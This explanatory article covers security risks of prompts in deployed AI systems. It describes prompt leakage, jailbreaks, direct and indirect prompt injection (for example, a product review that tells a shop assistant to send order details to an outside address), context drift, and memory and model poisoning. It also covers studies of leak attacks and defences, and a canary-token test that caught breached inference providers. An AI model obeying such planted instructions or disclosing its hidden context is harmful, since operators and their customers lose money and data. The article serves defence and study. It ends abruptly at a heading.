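# Security risks of prompts in deployed AI systems: leakage, jailbreaking, context drift and poisoning

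## How a deployed prompt is built and where it can be attacked

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies that build products on such a model steer it with prompts, which are instructions written in ordinary language, and seldom change the model itself. A few paragraphs can turn a general model into a tutor, a travel agent or a help desk, and the company can rewrite them in minutes.

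A deployed model receives its instructions in the same stream of text as customer complaints, retrieved web pages and emails from strangers. People can therefore extract the instructions, persuade the model to ignore them, or insert their own. Sometimes the model stops following its instructions during a long conversation, even without an attacker.

### What the model receives

In this hypothetical example, an online kitchenware shop has a support assistant on its website. The shop is the operator, the company that deploys the model in a product and writes its instructions. A customer types that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Before the model receives her message, the shop's application, ordinary software that sits between the website and the model, combines it with text from several other sources.

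| Part | What it holds in the shop's assistant | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions: be polite, discuss only orders and products, refund up to £50 without asking staff | The shop |
| Tool descriptions | What the assistant can call on: look up an order, issue a refund, send an email | The shop, or the outside firm that supplies the tool |
| Retrieved documents | The returns policy; the kettle's product page, with its reviews | The shop, and anyone who can post a review |
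| Memory | Notes from earlier visits, such as a preference for email | The assistant, from whatever it read on those visits |
| Conversation | The messages so far and the results of any tools | The customer, the assistant, and whoever wrote the text that a tool brings back |
| New message | The complaint about the kettle | The customer |

All of this text is the context. The customer sees her own messages and the replies, but she usually does not see the system prompt, which comes first, or the tool descriptions and notes. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of the material available to a model: instructions, retrieved documents, tools, memory and state.

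The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each time the customer writes, the application rebuilds the context and sends all of it with the new message added. Tool use also adds to the context. The model cannot pay out a refund itself, so it writes a request in a set format. The application's code carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. A model that can act through tools is called an agent. The shop's assistant is a simple agent, but it can move money and send email.

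Software splits the context into tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and the model receives them as one long sequence. Markers in the sequence show where the operator's text ends and the customer's begins. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over a customer's message, and a customer's message priority over text from a web page. This training works much of the time, but it produces only a tendency, and no separate mechanism checks whether the model has followed the ranking in a given case.

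In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark some text as data, but these methods add the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. A database can keep commands and data strictly separate, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever achieve this for language models.

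If the £50 refund limit appears only in the system prompt, the model can still issue a larger refund. A check in the refund tool's code that rejects any larger sum enforces the limit whatever the model writes.

### Leaks, overrides, drift and poisoning

Prompt leakage is the disclosure of a system prompt, or of other text sent to a model, to someone not meant to see it. In the shop, a curious customer asks questions until the assistant repeats its instructions. She needs access only to the chat box, and the assistant's behaviour does not change afterwards, but the shop cannot take back what she has copied. The harm depends on what was leaked. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, rate the leak of general behavioural guidance as potentially minor, and the leak of credentials, private data or exploitable security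 policies as a real breach. The shop's prompt falls between the two, because a fraudster who learns of the £50 threshold knows what size of claim will avoid human review.

A jailbreak, which also comes through the user's messages, is input that gets a model to do what its rules or safety training forbid. The shop has told the assistant to stick to orders and products, and the model's developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests in any product. A customer might present a forbidden request as fiction, or work up to it gradually over many messages. A successful jailbreak normally affects only that conversation, because the next customer's context starts without it. But anyone who learns the method can try it on the same model until the developer or the operator finds a fix.

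Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions other than the operator's or the user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the chat, for example as a fake notice from the shop's management about a new refund limit. As with a jailbreak, the text enters in a user's message and its effect normally ends with the conversation, although that does not reverse a refund already paid.

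In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and needs no access to the chat. Suppose someone posts a review of the kettle that tells the assistant to send order details to an outside address. When the customer with the cracked kettle asks her question, the application retrieves the product page, and the planted text enters the context with it. The danger lasts as long as the application can find that text, and it extends to every customer whose question brings up that page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's model will approve it.

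The effect of an injection depends on which tools the model can call. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of an outsider who lacks them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. For the shop, that means assuming a stranger can issue refunds and send email from the company's account.

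Context drift happens without an attacker, when a model moves away from its instructions as its context grows, changes or is summarized. Part of the cause may be that models use long inputs unevenly. Loweimi and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve in which performance is best when the relevant material is at the beginning or end of the input and worst when it is in the middle. A system prompt at the very start is therefore fairly well placed, but if the customer says in her tenth message out of sixty that she wants a replacement and no refund, that instruction is worse placed.

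Length also causes trouble because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the application may replace the older conversation with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction, and any instruction left out of the summary is lost. Drift lasts until the conversation ends or someone notices and restates the instruction.

Prompt poisoning means putting unauthorised instructions into stored text that later enters the context. In the simplest case, an employee or an intruder edits the file that holds the system prompt, and every customer talks to an altered assistant from the next request until somebody restores the file. An attacker could also poison the assistant's memory by planting a review that leads it to save a false note about a customer. The note would come back on each later visit, even after the shop had deleted the review. Poisoning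 overlaps with indirect injection, since a review is stored text too. It is clearest when the text sits somewhere the application treats as its own.

Model poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker adds hostile data to the texts the model learns from, and the unwanted behaviour becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The shop might adopt a model that someone else trained on tainted data, or it might train a model further on old support chats in which an attacker had planted hostile text. Rewriting the system prompt does not remove the behaviour, which can persist until someone retrains or replaces the model. Respan, a company that sells security tests for agents, notes that a poisoned model can pass routine testing because it misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears.

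Real attacks often combine several of these. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe one in which an attacker plants a document in a company's retrieval store. The document acts as an indirect injection when the application fetches it, and the model then leaks its prompt and calls a tool that has more privileges than it needs.

### Loose terms

Writers define jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use jailbreaking only for violations of safety policies and prompt injection only for cases where attacker-controlled content passes as instructions, but they accept that a jailbreak can be a kind of injection or the goal of one. The NCSC has described prompt injection as any user input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way, including producing offensive content. By that definition, most jailbreaks are injections. The March 2026 version of the UK government's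 guidance *AI Insights* counts prompt leaking as a type of injection. It first describes jailbreaking as an attempt to get round a model's ethical constraints and later as a way into the model's "internal workings". The second description is misleading, since a person can jailbreak a chatbot just by sending it messages.

"Poisoning" causes more confusion, because the word doesn't specify what the attacker has poisoned. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make this criticism and list possible targets, including pretraining data, retrieval stores, tool descriptions and memory. *AI Insights* uses the term "RAG poisoning", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents and adding them to the context. RAG poisoning doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can fix it by cleaning the document store, which wouldn't fix a poisoned model.

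### The OWASP ranking of 2026

Developers and auditors often take their list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. OWASP released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications in August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth, and hidden context exposure is eighth.

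The last of these was called system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now covers everything in the context that the user cannot see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. OWASP's categories do not exactly match the risks above. Prompt poisoning has no entry of its own. OWASP covers injections that persist in memory under prompt injection, while its poisoning entry, according to Respan, covers both training data and material that an application retrieves or reuses.

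Earlier editions ranked entries by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, of which 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to use. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders chose this split so that a single noisy year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but a wide gap between the votes and the incident data could still move an entry.

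The widest gap was for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh. Prompt injection ranked first because practitioners voted it first, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti goes further, telling readers that low counts mean the defences are working.

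This may well be right, but the count cannot establish it. Few incidents would be recorded if defences stopped most attacks, but also if few people attempted them or victims seldom reported them. Vulnerability databases mostly catalogue flaws in particular software products, and a shop whose assistant had paid out some false refunds would have little reason to file an entry. Some injections may also be counted under another category. One that ends in the theft of customer data could reasonably be filed under sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list, and any incident filed that way would make injection look rarer than it is.

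Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. This also seems to conflict with the idea that defence is winning, but the two claims can both be true if the protection comes mainly from the software around the model, such as the hard limit in the refund tool. Checking this would require the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed with particular defences switched on and off, and a tally of published incidents includes neither.

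## A test of 1,200 applications for leaking prompts

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant running on an OpenAI model. Within days, users got it to repeat its system prompt, including the internal codename "Sydney", which the prompt told it not to disclose. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) cites this as one of the early reports that simple questions could recover a commercial product's prompt. Later studies of deployed applications usually each covered a few dozen to a few hundred on a single platform, so it was hard to tell how general the problem was.

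In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six platforms and found that about nine in ten leaked their prompts.

### How the researchers counted leaks

The team tested 200 public applications from each of six platforms where developers build and share assistants: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They chose applications that differed in popularity, function and category. They took their attack queries from public online collections and used only the ordinary chat interface. Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, they sent each one ten times.

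It is hard to tell whether an answer contains the real prompt, because a model asked for its instructions may write something that looks like a system prompt but is partly or wholly invented. The researchers couldn't see the original prompts, so where they had a developer's contact details, they asked whether the text was genuine. For the rest, they looked for queries that produced text with the same meaning in at least seven of ten runs. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and the case counted as a leak only if both agreed.

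Consistency across runs is weaker evidence of a leak than a developer's confirmation. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, but a model could also repeat the same plausible guess, such as instructions that any travel planner would have. The team contacted 368 developers, so about two thirds of the leaks must be supported only by the consistency test, and some of those texts may include invented details. Invention can hardly explain every leak, though, because one extracted text contained an access key that the developer then cancelled.

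Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompts. The leakage rate ranged from 81.0% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst. With 200 applications per platform, that gap is too wide to be explained by chance, but the researchers replaced the platforms' names with letters, so outsiders can't link it to a particular model or design. An application counted as leaking if one query worked reliably, so the rates reflect what a persistent user can obtain. The chance that any single attempt works is presumably lower.

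About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had an instruction in the prompt against revealing it. The prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak are unknown, so we can't calculate exactly how often such instructions fail. But even if all 136 contained one, about 80% of the applications with an instruction (553 of 689) would still have leaked. The instruction may help a little, but it is far from enough to keep a prompt secret.

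### What the prompts gave away

Every leaked prompt contained the application's task description and rules, in enough detail for someone to build a copy. More sensitive material was much rarer.

| What leaked | Share of leaking applications | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Working logic | 100% | Task descriptions and operating rules |
| Workflow details | 5.1% | Names of workflows, patterns of tool use, input and output settings |
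| Knowledge base content | 4.7% | Private documents attached to the application |
| Developers' personal details | 2.9% | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | API keys, private service addresses, system identifiers |
| Internal platform instructions | 0.8% | Rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, mostly on one platform |

The 1.6% comes to about 17 applications. An API key works like a password that one program uses to get service from another. The developer of a popular travel planner had put a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in the system prompt so that the assistant could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could use Amap on the developer's account.

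The model never needed that key, because the application's own code can add it when passing a route request to the mapping service. The key then stays out of the context, so no question to the model can reveal it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* likewise recommends that developers move all credentials to systems that the model does not directly access.

An attacker can also use a leaked prompt in a later attack. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, a coding agent, that could let an attacker steal configuration files by using details in the prompt about a poorly protected tool. The platform rules in the bottom row of the table carry a similar risk, since an attacker can learn from them which requests the model will refuse and why.

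All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and acknowledged them under their bounty schemes, while the other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's published policy is that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program", because nobody can fix them directly as separate bugs. When Yang and colleagues wrote the paper, they had not yet heard of any fixes by the platforms. Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could see their prompts, and some had already removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys.

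### Attention drift

To find out why a plain instruction so often fails, Yang and colleagues inspected the internal workings of three open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small by current standards. They looked at attention, the mechanism through which earlier tokens in the context influence the next one.

For each token it generates, the model computes a score for every token already in the context. The score measures how well two lists of numbers match: a query vector, which reflects what the model is about to produce, and a key vector, which belongs to the earlier token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

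weight of token i = exp(score of i) / (exp(score of 1) + exp(score of 2) + … + exp(score of n))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the context holds only two tokens, one from the operator's instruction not to reveal the prompt and one from an attacker's question. If their scores are 2 and 3, their weights are about 27% and 73%. If the attacker's token scores 5 instead, the weights are about 5% and 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Each extra point of difference multiplies the ratio between the weights by about 2.7, so a token that scores a few points lower can have almost no influence.

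For each model, the team combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attack queries into 200,000 cases. Another model, GPT-4.1, sorted the outcomes into clear leaks and clear refusals. The researchers then compared the average attention per token on the defensive instruction with that on the attack. The defensive instruction tended to receive a smaller share when attacks succeeded than when they failed, and the difference was already present at the first token of the answer. Yang and colleagues call this shift "attention drift". It happens within a single answer, whereas context drift builds up as a conversation grows or changes.

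They also traced where the imbalance arises. The model's internal representations of the two groups of tokens were about equally strong. The bias towards the attack was slight in the key vectors, clear in the scores, and much larger after softmax. They argue that the query vector reflects the model's task of answering the latest message, so it matches that message's tokens better than those of a standing rule.

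The measured gaps in score are much smaller than the gap of 3 in the example above. Yang and colleagues analysed only scores of zero or more, because most scores were negative and contributed little. On Llama-3.1-8B, 3.6% of attack tokens and 3.3% of defensive tokens had such scores, which averaged 0.73 and 0.63 respectively. Those figures would give an attack token roughly a fifth more attention. Yet in the successful attack they use as an illustration, the defensive instruction receives almost no attention. So large a drop probably depends on a few tokens with unusually high scores, which can't be seen in the averages.

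It is less certain that attention drift causes the leaks. The researchers call it a root cause in some places and say in others that it is closely associated with successful attacks. The comparison between leaks and refusals supports only the association. A model might attend less to the defensive instruction because earlier steps of its computation have already determined that it will answer the question. Low attention would then be a symptom. Separating the two explanations would require changing the attention while holding everything else fixed.

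The team's own defence, AREA (short for "attention re-anchoring"), comes near to such an experiment. It inserts a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors that don't correspond to any words, between the defensive instruction and the user's message. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only these vectors, with three aims:

- The first token of the answer should give more attention to the defensive instruction than to the user's message.
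- When someone tries to extract the prompt, the model should produce a set refusal.
- On ordinary questions, its answers should stay close to those it gives without the defence.

Leakage falls sharply with AREA, as the attention account predicts, and this is encouraging for the defence. But the second aim trains the refusal directly, which could reduce leakage even if attention played no special part, so the result only suggests that attention is the cause.

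### Protection and usability

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, LeakBench, to compare AREA with earlier defences. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 attack queries for each of the three models and about 5,000 ordinary questions. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. A low leakage score means that little of the prompt came out. The two usability scores measure how good the answers to ordinary questions were and how closely the application kept to its undefended behaviour. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B:

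| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) | Unchanged behaviour (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Four published ways of padding or rewording the prompt | 5.63 to 7.09 | 7.13 to 7.59 | 6.59 to 7.03 |
| PromptKeeper: checks answers for signs of a leak | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation: replaces the prompt with learned vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
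| SysVec: moves the prompt into the model's inner layers | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA: keeps the prompt and adds learned vectors | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

Adding instructions keeps the application working well but leaves the prompt exposed. PromptKeeper tries to detect leaks from an answer's probability under the model, which works poorly when ordinary answers vary a lot, as they do in open-ended applications. It protected against leaks better on the other two models, with scores of about 2.5, but answer quality on those models fell below 4.5.

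PromptObfuscation and SysVec protect well because the context no longer contains the prompt as text. But the learned replacement has to reproduce everything the prompt did, and its training examples can't cover all the rules of a complicated application. AREA avoids this problem by keeping the original text in the context. It protects slightly less well, but on this model its answer quality is about a third higher than PromptObfuscation's. Training AREA takes about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end chip, compared with roughly 12 to 39 minutes for the other two.

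AREA also resisted several attacks designed with knowledge of how it works, with leakage scores of 1.00 to 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 for an undefended model. It did worse in a deliberately pessimistic test, in which the attacker generated many queries and the experimenters picked the most successful by comparing the answers with the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between answers and prompt reached about 0.67, where 1 is identical. Most of what leaked was paraphrase, which would still be enough to reveal a refund limit. Real attackers don't have the original prompt to compare against, so this result is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of what they would recover.

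Soft prompts are hard for most operators to use because they require access to the model's input layer. A small company that rents a model through an API, the interface through which its software exchanges text with the model, doesn't have that access, so the platform that runs the model would have to offer the defence. In a trial on agents whose framework accepted only text, the team converted the vectors into ordinary tokens, and the defence still reduced leakage without much harm to the agents' work.

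Jawad and Brunel designed their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, for operators who have only API access. A second language model writes candidate passages, called shields, to add at the end of the system prompt. Software tests each candidate against 50 attack queries and a set of ordinary questions, then shows the best candidates and their scores to the second model, which writes five more. The search aims to minimize leakage while keeping usefulness above a set threshold, for example 90% of the original. Jawad and Brunel report significantly less leakage than with established defences and no loss of function on the closed OpenAI models they tested.

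Jawad and Brunel measure leakage for each attack as the share of the prompt's tokens that reappear in the answer in the same order. They then combine the 50 results into a score that gives most weight to the worst leaks. They give a score below 0.65 as an example of when to stop searching. With their formula and settings, the search could stop while every attack still recovered about a quarter of the prompt, or while a single attack recovered 64% of it and the others nothing. A long prompt with one sensitive line could therefore meet this standard and still leak that line.

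### Watching a series of queries

The defences so far act on the prompt or on a single answer. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for patterns across a user's messages. Someone might ask about an assistant's guidelines, then about their order, then about the precise wording. Each question could be innocent, but together they look like an attempt to reconstruct the prompt. Ordinary injection detectors are poorly suited to detecting this. When Yang and colleagues tried one called DataSentinel on LeakBench, it caught only 38.3% of the attack queries, many of which contain no obvious attempt to override anything.

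Nayan and colleagues' system, AdvGuard, runs in front of the model and analyzes only the user's queries. It gives each query a risk score and blocks any that score above 0.8. It compares each remaining query with the earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar one if the two are close enough in meaning. Repeated rewording of the same request produces a growing cluster of linked queries. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity, and a small neural network then uses the pattern of links to distinguish attacks from harmless repetition, such as a user repeatedly asking for changes to the same essay. If the network classifies the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard refuses further queries in that session.

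The researchers mixed queries from four published attack methods into ordinary traffic, with nine harmless queries for every attack query. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Of two existing filters, PromptGuard caught about 35% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attack method that uses a trained model to write its questions, and LLM Guard caught about 72%. Two attacks that adapt to each answer recovered an exact copy of the prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard in place. AdvGuard added 33 milliseconds per query on average.

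PromptKeeper and PromptObfuscation prevented exact copies about as well as AdvGuard in that experiment. PromptKeeper's result looks better than its LeakBench result on Llama-3.1-8B, but the two tests used different models and attacks, and only the LeakBench score reflects partial leaks. AdvGuard has the advantage of needing neither the protected prompt nor the model's answers.

The pattern analysis starts only when a cluster contains 30 queries. Before that, AdvGuard depends on the risk score for single queries, and many prompts leak at that stage. Each query that Yang and colleagues used worked on its own. In a separate test with the pattern analysis switched off, the risk score caught at least 95% of attack queries from five collections, so it is useful against known styles of question. On long conversations it caught only 69%, and adding the pattern analysis raised that to 100%.

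A false alarm rate of 3.4% may also be too high for a busy service, where attacks are much rarer than one query in ten. If one query in a thousand is an attack, then out of a million queries AdvGuard would catch up to 1,000 attack queries and flag about 34,000 harmless ones. The rate varied with the kind of traffic. It was below 1% in 16 of the 20 tests, and zero in seven of those, so some services might see few false alarms. But an alarm from the pattern analysis shuts the user out for the rest of the session.

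Nayan and colleagues don't claim that AdvGuard protects against attackers who split an attack across accounts, instructions that arrive in retrieved documents or tool results, or compromised infrastructure, including the theft of stored prompts from a provider. All the test queries were in English. The system clears its record at intervals, for example every 24 hours, so an attacker can spread questions over several days.

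### The dispute over secrecy

OWASP told developers in 2025 that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. Its example is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit. Like the kitchenware shop's refund limit, this limit needs a check outside the model, even if the number stays hidden. OWASP adds that users can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions by trying different requests and observing the replies, even if they never see the wording.

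The broader 2026 entry, Hidden Context Exposure, likewise advises developers to work "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", as quoted by Invicti. The entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and it grades severity from informational to critical. Critical cases are those where a leak could lead to large-scale data theft or let an attacker run code. SecureFlag, summarising the entry, says exposure becomes a security matter when the text reveals things like secrets, policy logic or tool definitions that materially help an attacker.

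By that standard, most of the 1,064 leaks were minor security problems, since only a small share exposed keys, documents or personal details. Yang and colleagues see more at stake because they regard the prompt itself as valuable property. Jawad and Brunel agree. They describe the prompt of many commercial products as the company's core intellectual property, and point to online marketplaces where people sell prompts. If a product consists of a rented model and a well-written prompt, a competitor who obtains the prompt has most of the product.

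OWASP's argument doesn't remove that loss, because a prompt that contains no passwords can still be worth copying. But protecting a prompt as a trade secret is difficult in practice. United States law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and anyone can question a public chatbot about its prompt. An instruction not to reveal the prompt looks like a weak measure when at least four in five applications with such an instruction leaked. Even if a company blocked every leak, a competitor could collect enough of the application's answers to infer instructions that would produce them, a technique researchers call prompt stealing.

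Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes some of its prompts. Its *System Prompts* lists those for the Claude website and mobile apps by model and date, going back to July 2024. These prompts don't apply to companies that use Claude through the API and write their own. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, praised Anthropic for including the older prompts, which let anyone compare successive versions. xAI also publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok.

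The prompts Anthropic publishes are much shorter than those people report extracting. A few hours after Claude Fable 5.1 was released in September 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted a text of more than 275,000 characters, about ten times as long as the published prompt. According to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, the text included definitions of 46 tools and rules on memory, search and copyright.

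In November, Pliny posted a longer text on the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) compares its 953,659 characters with the 31,881 in the published prompt and concludes that Anthropic had disclosed less than 3.4% of the full prompt. The comparison is misleading because, according to the article, he took the text from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the published prompt is for the chat website and apps. Some of the material, such as a guide to booking restaurant tables by phone, also seems out of place in a coding tool, so it isn't clear which product the text describes.

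Most of the extra length is tool definitions and manuals rather than a system prompt in the usual sense. About 330,000 characters define 128 tools, and another 428,000 hold 44 manuals for particular tasks. That leaves roughly 196,000 characters on behaviour, memory and safety, which is still about six times the length of the published prompt. This supports OWASP's decision to look beyond the system prompt, because an attacker can learn more about what an agent can do from its tool definitions and manuals than from its general rules of conduct.

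The article includes no confirmation from Anthropic that the text is complete or accurate. A model that recites hundreds of thousands of characters may skip passages, merge them or fill gaps with plausible inventions, and whoever extracts the text can't tell from it alone. If a published prompt covers the same product, anyone can compare the overlapping part word for word, but a close match wouldn't prove that the rest is genuine.

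## Two million prompts with planted secrets

In the study of 1,200 applications, prompts leaked because a model repeated them to a user. A prompt can also leak before the model responds, because it may pass through several companies on the way. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), which the industrial security company Dragos published on 19 November, describes a test of those companies. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, and his team sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services, then watched for attempts to use the secrets. They found that attackers had broken into at least three of the companies that run models.

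### The route to the model

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so many companies, called inference providers, offer to run the same model. The kitchenware shop can avoid signing up with each provider by using a router, a service such as OpenRouter that accepts requests through one API and passes each to one of many providers.

When the customer writes about her kettle, the shop's application sends the router the whole context, including the refund limit and the notes from her earlier visits. The router reads the request to find out which model the shop wants, then forwards it to a provider. One of the provider's servers checks the request before passing it to the machine that runs the model. The reply comes back the same way. Encryption protects the text as it travels between companies, but each company decrypts it to do its part of the work.

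Some sellers run no model themselves and pass requests to another company. On some marketplaces, the seller with the lowest price gets the request. According to anoni.net's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of Dragos's post and the companies' statements, a request sent through a router often passes through more than one intermediary, and each can see the full prompt and reply. The shop might have a contract with only the first intermediary.

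Operators who worry about this can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing a request. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to ZDR endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model). But the provider still has the text in readable form while processing the request, and the shop can't inspect the provider's systems to confirm that nothing remains afterwards.

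### Secrets used only once

Moore's team tested the routes from outside with canary tokens. These are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use is a warning. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists four kinds: access keys to an empty account on AWS (Amazon's cloud service), server login passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. The team put each secret in only one prompt, sent to one provider. It also controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use a secret, so when someone tried one, the team could look up which prompt had contained it.

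A hit shows which request leaked, but not always which company leaked it. If a router, a reseller and a host all handled the prompt, any of them could have been the source, so the team also had to compare and trace routes. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), they traced about 2,000 paths and found several hundred unidentified systems. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. An intermediary that can add text to the context can also add instructions, which is a separate risk from eavesdropping.

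### Three breaches

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, in late October, attackers stole every request the team sent to one provider during a few short periods (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys.

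Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. This suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, which a promise to delete prompts after processing does not prevent.

The thief tried some keys within hours, looked through the account's storage, searched for more credentials and attempted to add new users, which would have preserved the thief's access even if the account's owner cancelled the stolen key. The Hacker News reports tens of thousands of calls to AWS in total. That is at least a hundred or so per key, so software probably made most of them. On 1 November the same attacker began using an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to check that the keys still worked.

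In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR, according to anoni.net. Moore, quoted by Constantin, says a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the three providers at once, since a single rented server used secrets from both.

Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. The canaries can't prove this, but the inference is reasonable because the providers processed the canaries alongside ordinary traffic, and an attacker who could tell the two apart would have had good reason to avoid the canaries.

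### Resellers and a Chinese laboratory

Some of the leaks happened without a break-in, because sellers on one marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected what customers sent. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand and then tried several of the AWS keys.

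One of those keys had travelled through a different router, whose provider was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The provider has since told Dragos that it has stopped. Until then, an operator that chose this router to avoid the marketplace could still have had its prompts sent there.

The Hacker News also describes a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos doesn't name, whose systems opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two thirds for requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so there is no sign that the settings helped. The same system also opened links from prompts sent to American hosts that resell the laboratory's models, which means those prompts were reaching the laboratory too. Later, a program on another company's cloud tried to copy private code repositories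 mentioned in prompts, but only when the prompts had been sent to that laboratory's models.

An automatic visit to a link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a login with a stolen key, because security software may open links to check whether they are dangerous. The Chinese developer MiniMax gave a similar explanation on 24 November in reply to OpenRouter's report. According to anoni.net's summary, MiniMax's security monitoring extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, then logged the addresses and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the logged addresses. Apart from the visits to those addresses, it found no disclosure of prompts or replies to third parties in the requests it checked.

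Moore reportedly went further, saying that unknown people had been able to access confidential data sent to MiniMax even though users had forbidden the company to store it. His account comes from Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), a Ukrainian trade-press summary of a Reuters story. The two accounts conflict on how much data leaked, but even by its own account, MiniMax kept parts of requests that customers had marked as not to be stored. A private link can be as sensitive as a password if anyone who has it can open the document.

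In one case, people opened a link themselves. Twenty-four days after the team sent a prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, users in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the poster must have found the rest in stored data. The Hacker News concludes that the poster was reading a saved copy of the full prompt, although a log of links would have been enough to find it.

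### What the companies did

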